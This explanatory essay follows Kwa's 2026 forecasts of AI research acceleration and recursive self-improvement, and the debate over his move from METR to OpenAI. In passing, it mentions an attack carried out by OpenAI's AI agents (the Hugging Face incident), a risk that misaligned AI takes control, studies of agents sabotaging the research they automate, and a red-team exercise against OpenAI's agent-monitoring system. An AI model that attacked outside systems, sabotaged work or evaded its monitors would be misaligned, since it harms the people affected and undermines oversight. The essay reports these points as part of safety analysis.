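Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the METR trend with data from inside AI companies. He estimated the horizons for METR's tasks indirectly, from another index of AI capability. At 80% success, they were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Missing context could explain a good part of this gap, because contractors were much slower than maintainers in METR's own test. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026, which a constant lack of context can't explain.

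In the January list, Kwa still defended a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and an extrapolated date of 2030 for a one-month horizon. For tasks like METR's, that date now looks too late. A working month is about two doublings from a working week, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a one-month horizon during 2027. It is much less clear whether real research work is on a similar schedule.

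### A forecast without time horizons

The AI Futures Model, from the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the time horizon trend to predict when AI will be able to automate coding. One of its 33 parameters, for how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last, can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined to determine such a parameter. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead proposes a model that has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizon.

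Let L be human research labour, C computing power, and S software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability developers get out of a given amount of computing power. Let f be the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The model has two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

In the first, AI does its share of the tasks so quickly that humans can spend all their time on the rest. If f is 0.9, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour as before. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how much harder it becomes to improve software as the software gets more efficient. In the second, σ is a logistic curve that approaches 1 without reaching it, so AI never automates everything. E is the level of C × S at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises beyond that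 level.

Kwa took the inputs from other models and from asking around, and called them "basically educated guesses". He assumed that at the start of 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks. He also assumed that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that human labour would double every year until 2029. Going from 50% to 73% automation would take between 4.5 and 67 times more C × S (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). Kwa drew the uncertain parameters at random from such ranges and ran the model many times. The median run reached 99% automation in 2032, and most runs reached 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

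A rough calculation gives nearly the same date. With the middle values, going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires C × S to grow about two million-fold. That product is growing 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, so this would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. The calculation leaves out the feedback from automation to research, so the date depends mostly on current growth rates and the assumed shape of the automation curve.

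A commenter on LessWrong found much the same thing by setting software progress to zero in the model, which still reached 99% automation by 2045. Kwa agreed that the shape of the curve was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. In Kwa's tests, β and v made the most difference, but the date moved past 2036 only when both β and 1/v were high. The range for β might be too low. Kwa had separately spent a couple of hours on data from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found that speed rose at best in proportion to effort. That corresponds to a β of at least 1, which is the top of Kwa's range.

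One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought Kwa's forecast was implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa accepted that an all-things-considered view should be less certain than his model, which had taken about 15 hours to build and write up. They disagreed more about whether measuring uplift would narrow the uncertainty. Kwa argued that if AI gave researchers little help before 2025 and noticeable help by 2026, the automation curve must be steep, which counts against very late dates. The developer replied that there was hardly any evidence on current uplift or its trend.

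### How much faster are Anthropic's researchers?

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate serial uplift at Anthropic from one published figure in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026). Serial uplift is the factor by which researchers would have to speed up at everything they do to get the same benefit without AI. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This figure is an average over everyone who contributes code, and doesn't show how much the typical contributor's output changed.

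Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. The simplest economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, raises each input to the power of its share of the time and multiplies the results. If AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code, the uplift is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

That model makes an assumption about how well code can substitute for other research work. If the two are strong complements, extra code is nearly worthless without more of everything else. If they are strong substitutes, researchers can write more code instead. Kwa observed that the eightfold increase in code limits how much this matters. In a case with strong complements, researchers reduce coding to 17% of their time, so AI must have made them 23 times faster at it to produce all that code, and the uplift is 2.75. In a case with strong substitutes, they spend 95% of their time coding,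 so they need to be only 4.2 times faster, and the uplift is 3.07.

The title refers to the reason these numbers are so close. Near the Cobb-Douglas case, the effect of substitutability on the logarithm of uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor by which code increases. This is zero when M = e² ≈ 7.39, which is close to 8.

The coincidence removes only one source of uncertainty. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the simple formula gives 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa was quite unsure about this share but used a half throughout. Kwa also considered that AI might speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66.

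The more serious doubts are about the figure of 8. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, those who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Adjusting for a mid-range value of 1.83 lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be producing code that hardly matters, or coding more because it has become fun. People can't easily judge how much AI is helping them, since the developers in that trial believed it had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

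Nate Rush, who had commented on a draft, thought these problems were serious enough to invalidate the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush found an uplift of 2 plausible but objected to inferring so much from a single metric. A LessWrong commenter added that much of the new code probably goes into products, which may be a sensible use of Anthropic's time without speeding up its research.

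Kwa argued that wordiness could not explain most of the rise in code output from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 within two quarters, because AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period and the newer models didn't seem much wordier. This is reasonable, but it does little to address the worry about low-value code, which would also grow as code gets easier to produce. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5. That looks a bit high without better data on what the code is for, though any help AI gives with the rest of the job would push the true figure up. As a simple check, Kwa suggested having AI systems delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code and comparing how much is left.

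In April, Anthropic had said its own acceleration was "well short of" a doubling. Kwa thought the two estimates were compatible because Anthropic was describing overall progress, which also depends on computing power. In a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the overall speed-up equals researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.77, and a doubling requires an uplift of about 3.5. In July, four months before METR published its assessment from inside Anthropic, Kwa guessed that a doubling could happen within a year or so.

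## The move to OpenAI and the argument over it

In July 2026 Kwa had to estimate Anthropic's uplift from a single figure the company had chosen to publish. At the end of August Kwa moved to OpenAI, which has many such figures of its own. On or about Sunday 30 August, the day before starting there, Kwa posted a list of opinions on LessWrong, explaining that they might be hard to express later and that Kwa might also change them.

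Kwa's main stated reason for the move was to tell the world whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is imminent. That requires a good model of how RSI works, and Kwa expected to build a better one at OpenAI. Kwa thought AI progress probably wasn't self-reinforcing yet, but that once AI can fully replace human researchers, eight months would probably bring three or more years of progress. In the comments Kwa added that METR had been short of data, though this might soon change, and that working in industry would be informative in itself.

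Most of Kwa's remarks about OpenAI were critical. Kwa thought the company lacked the strategic awareness and thoughtfulness to build superintelligence responsibly. The post refers several times to the Hugging Face incident, an attack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out that summer. Kwa thought misaligned AI would more likely than not take control if OpenAI set off runaway progress within six months without applying the lessons of that incident. Kwa compared the public reports on the incident to the preliminary report issued after a plane crash, and thought a competent world would spend about $1 billion on experiments to find the causes. Kwa also thought the world would be better off if OpenAI stopped training new models, merged with Anthropic, or at least took the alignment of superintelligence more seriously. Kwa advised the average research engineer to choose METR over either company.

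Kwa also said the work "could easily be net negative" if the team couldn't publish something meaningful within four to six months, and that in that case Kwa would probably quit or transfer to something more clearly good. That puts the deadline between the end of December 2026 and the end of February 2027. Kwa had some sign that OpenAI's leadership wanted the team to publish, but didn't know whether the result would be meaningful.

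Many commenters thought the move was a mistake. Kwa later reminded them that the post was more a list of "preregistered opinions" than an announcement, and was never meant as a full justification. It leaned negative because Kwa expected it to be harder to criticize OpenAI from inside, and it left out some of the positives.

### Who gains from measuring RSI

The same measurements can both warn the public and help OpenAI move faster. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the second effect to be larger. He thought most people at OpenAI don't take RSI very seriously and that this slows them down. A senior Anthropic employee had told him that Anthropic would move about twice as fast if its whole staff absorbed how powerful AI is becoming, and Ngo's "wild" guess for OpenAI was four times as fast. He expected Kwa to convince sceptical colleagues and so make them race harder. Even a chart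 that Kwa intended as a warning could do this. Managers might present it at a company-wide meeting as something to worry about, but staff would learn from it which work gets people promoted.

Ngo advised Kwa to spend a few weeks getting to know OpenAI's culture and then quit. He wanted Kwa to stop trying to persuade people at OpenAI, or people who listen to OpenAI, to take RSI more seriously, though he didn't want Kwa to hide any beliefs.

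Other commenters worried more that OpenAI could use a detailed model of RSI to learn which inputs matter most and, for instance, how to divide its computing power between training AI models and running them. One thought that building such a model might be worse than working on RSI directly, because somebody else would have done the direct work anyway, whereas a good model could make every RSI researcher at the company more effective. Another suggested safer topics, such as forecasts published without the underlying model, or studies of how an AI might sabotage the research it is automating.

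Kwa found Ngo's point "really alarming" and couldn't rule out the factor of four. Kwa agreed that new tests of progress towards RSI would do harm on average, since developers can optimise for them, and preferred other data: transcripts, surveys, code output adjusted for quality, and how computing power is split between experiments and running models. Kwa thought these would cause less acceleration relative to the understanding gained. Kwa also planned to check in the first few weeks whether researchers came away from Kwa's interviews more excited about RSI.

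A few people supported the move. One, who disclosed being a close friend of Kwa's, was weakly in favour because they expected Kwa's work to hasten society taking RSI seriously more than it hastened the point when it would be too late to intervene. A new colleague at OpenAI argued that most capabilities researchers continue their work because they think AI is still too weak for imperfect alignment to be very dangerous, so proof of runaway progress would persuade them to slow down. Kwa hoped these researchers would put more effort into safety, but thought it was fairly common for people not to be thinking about the question at all.

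OpenAI's two reports since then allow a partial test. Kwa had little to do with the September one, partly because of caution about acceleration, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI published it under the company's name without naming an author. Part of *Research acceleration* is useful to governments in the way Kwa hoped. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning workloads analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A government that wants to slow AI by restricting the most dangerous models would learn from this that most of the computing power moves to other models, and it's hard to see how the same fact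 would help anyone build AI faster.

According to the report, by mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Outsiders could take these figures as a warning, but a rival could also use them as a spending target. Kwa asked LessWrong readers which of the report's graphs they thought had done more good than harm.

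The report gives weaker evidence of how much faster research has become. OpenAI considered the measurements preliminary and expected overall progress to lag behind them. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. People still made nearly all the high-level plans. To find out how often agents succeed, OpenAI had an AI system classify a random 2% of conversations. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

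The November report, also called *Research acceleration*, updates these figures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without help changed as follows:

| Time a human would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates, such as 79% for agents monitoring training runs and only 25% for agents writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports that the heaviest users now spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development. The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. They understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over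 harder work as agents get better, but overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well.

It isn't clear how much Kwa contributed to the November report. One commenter had predicted that OpenAI would want a rising line by the METR graph's author. Kwa answered that nobody had asked him for one during seven interviews. He said the hiring manager, Kevin Liu, had mostly discussed data sources, the correction Kwa's July post made for wordy code, and how much detail the team could publish.

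### Doing the work from outside

Several commenters thought Kwa should model RSI at METR, at Forethought, or with the team behind *AI 2027*. Kwa agreed that this would be less likely to do harm but expected it to be much slower. One objector replied that Kwa was treating METR's shortage of data as fixed rather than as a problem to solve, for example by lobbying the companies or campaigning for laws that give outsiders access.

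METR was already solving part of the problem. Its staff had begun work inside Anthropic on 12 August, nearly three weeks before Kwa changed jobs, and stayed until 29 October. Their work led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

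METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gives 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

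Kwa was right that inside data would matter. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that including unreleased models makes it very hard to believe that Anthropic made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace, though someone who looked only at public models could argue this. He also reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa had used in July, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

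But the people who got the inside data weren't Anthropic employees, which counts against the claim that Kwa had to join a lab to see such data. METR couldn't publish most of it, however. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could report the redactions and freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. An OpenAI employee faces a similar limit on publishing and may have less freedom to point out what is missing.

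According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential details from speeding up its rivals. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, but this still supports the objectors' view that a detailed account of what drives research is valuable to anyone pursuing RSI. The overall speed-up, which matters most to the public, was safe enough to publish. If the same is true at OpenAI, Kwa could do a lot of good by publishing headline estimates but not the list of bottlenecks, although OpenAI would still have it.

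Kwa's job still has one advantage, because METR's published work inside OpenAI this autumn did not cover research speed. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehaviour. An outside assessment of OpenAI's research speed, like the one at Anthropic, would considerably weaken the case for Kwa's move.

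### Laws, company thresholds and the "High" rating

When a commenter asked why Kwa didn't simply work to make RSI illegal, Kwa answered that nobody understands RSI well enough to enforce such a law, and that even a milder rule, such as a ban on using AI systems less than nine months old for AI research, would need a justification before it could pass.

Critics thought this got politics wrong. One said that legislatures pass laws without good models all the time. This critic added that the AI safety community holds back from demanding a ban partly because it is too close to the AI companies, and that it gets closer each time a respected member joins one. Another thought a national agreement could work with present knowledge and worried that a finer model would create false confidence. A commenter disagreed, arguing that persuading a politician usually takes many small nudges and that a good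 model could be one of them. It would then make sense to show the model privately to policymakers likely to interpret it well. Someone replied in the thread that keeping models private would massively reduce their effect, good and bad.

Kwa's premise that the field doesn't have a reliable model looks correct, at least, because two informed people's methods give answers that differ by a factor of nearly three. Cotra estimated how large an uplift to researchers' labour would double the overall pace of progress. Capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used in training, so if the growth of computing power hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms,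 or four to nine times. Cotra settled on roughly ten because the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Greenblatt's formula gives about 3.5 for the same doubling.

Laws need not wait for one, because a rule could refer to the overall rate of progress, which METR was able to estimate without settling this question. But applying the companies' own rules already requires part of what Kwa wants to provide. A doubling of the rate of progress meets Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration only if the plausible cause is AI automating research, not more computing power. With METR's central figures, counting 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives only about 1.7 times the old rate, so whether the threshold is met depends on how strictly one reads the rule. Cotra quotes a filing for investors in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

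In May METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

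OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels that call for stronger safeguards. A model rates "High" for AI self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires roughly a superhuman AI researcher. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 before its June release. In the August post, Kwa thought the model very likely gave researchers more help than "High" requires, though OpenAI might have data showing otherwise.

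Taken literally, the definition of "High" sets a low bar. Giving everyone on a project one assistant would at most double the size of the team, which helps less than making everyone twice as fast. Kwa therefore estimated that "High" implies a serial uplift of less than two. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic that July was about 2.5, so a similar uplift at OpenAI would have met the definition.

The figures from inside OpenAI fit this view but don't prove it. By mid-August its agents were working about three days for every human workday, and by September the company had announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But in March, agents finished only 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and a good mid-career engineer would do far better. The definition concerns the model's impact, so an unreliable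 agent could still qualify if it is fast and cheap enough. OpenAI would have to measure uplift to settle the matter, which is a decent reason to have someone in Kwa's role.

Kwa also thought OpenAI had probably set "High" too low, because the gap between it and "Critical" is enormous. A company can reach "High" early and then reach no other level until AI is better than its best researchers, which Kwa expects only late in the process. Kwa suggested adding a level in between.

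### Staying independent inside OpenAI

One objector expected Kwa to do harm without feeling guilty about it. The objector predicted that OpenAI would tell Kwa about the safety benefits of the work, such as better thresholds or more money for security, but not about decisions Kwa would dislike, such as training smaller models because Kwa's analysis had shown that speed was the main bottleneck. Safety-minded colleagues would praise the work, and Kwa would seldom meet the people using it to plan faster research.

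This is a serious problem for one of Kwa's safeguards, a committee of friends who would judge whether the work was harmful and press Kwa to quit if so. Kwa was open to the idea in principle, although it seemed difficult in practice. Friends outside the company would see even less of the evidence than Kwa does, and would get most of it from Kwa. Kwa had also drafted a list of conditions for quitting, which is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. Another commenter urged Kwa to publish the list, since otherwise nobody else can check it.

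Asked why they might resist pressure better than most people, Kwa cited a reputation for independent thinking at METR and having left the MIRI project partly over disagreements with Soares. Kwa had also put many opinions on record and had signed no agreement that forbids criticising OpenAI. More generally, Kwa argued that company staff mostly agree with their employers because people who already agree choose to join, and that someone with four years in the field and settled views could, with some care, avoid being corrupted. Kwa admitted having no experience of corporate politics.

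These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Kwa would notice a disagreement and act on it, but they don't help much if Kwa never learns the relevant facts. Kwa also hadn't settled what happens when a piece of work would both improve the model of RSI and speed RSI up. A commenter expected OpenAI to welcome such work, given the company's goals. Kwa had talked to some people there but didn't consider the risk dealt with, and thought work on transparency might free someone else to work on acceleration.

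After starting at OpenAI, Kwa was still unsure whether RSI metrics were strongly positive on balance, and put off deciding until after talking to well-informed people inside and outside the company. OpenAI's November report came less than three months into the job, which shows that the company is willing to publish something. Kwa hasn't said publicly what would be meaningful enough to justify staying, so it is unclear whether the report qualifies.
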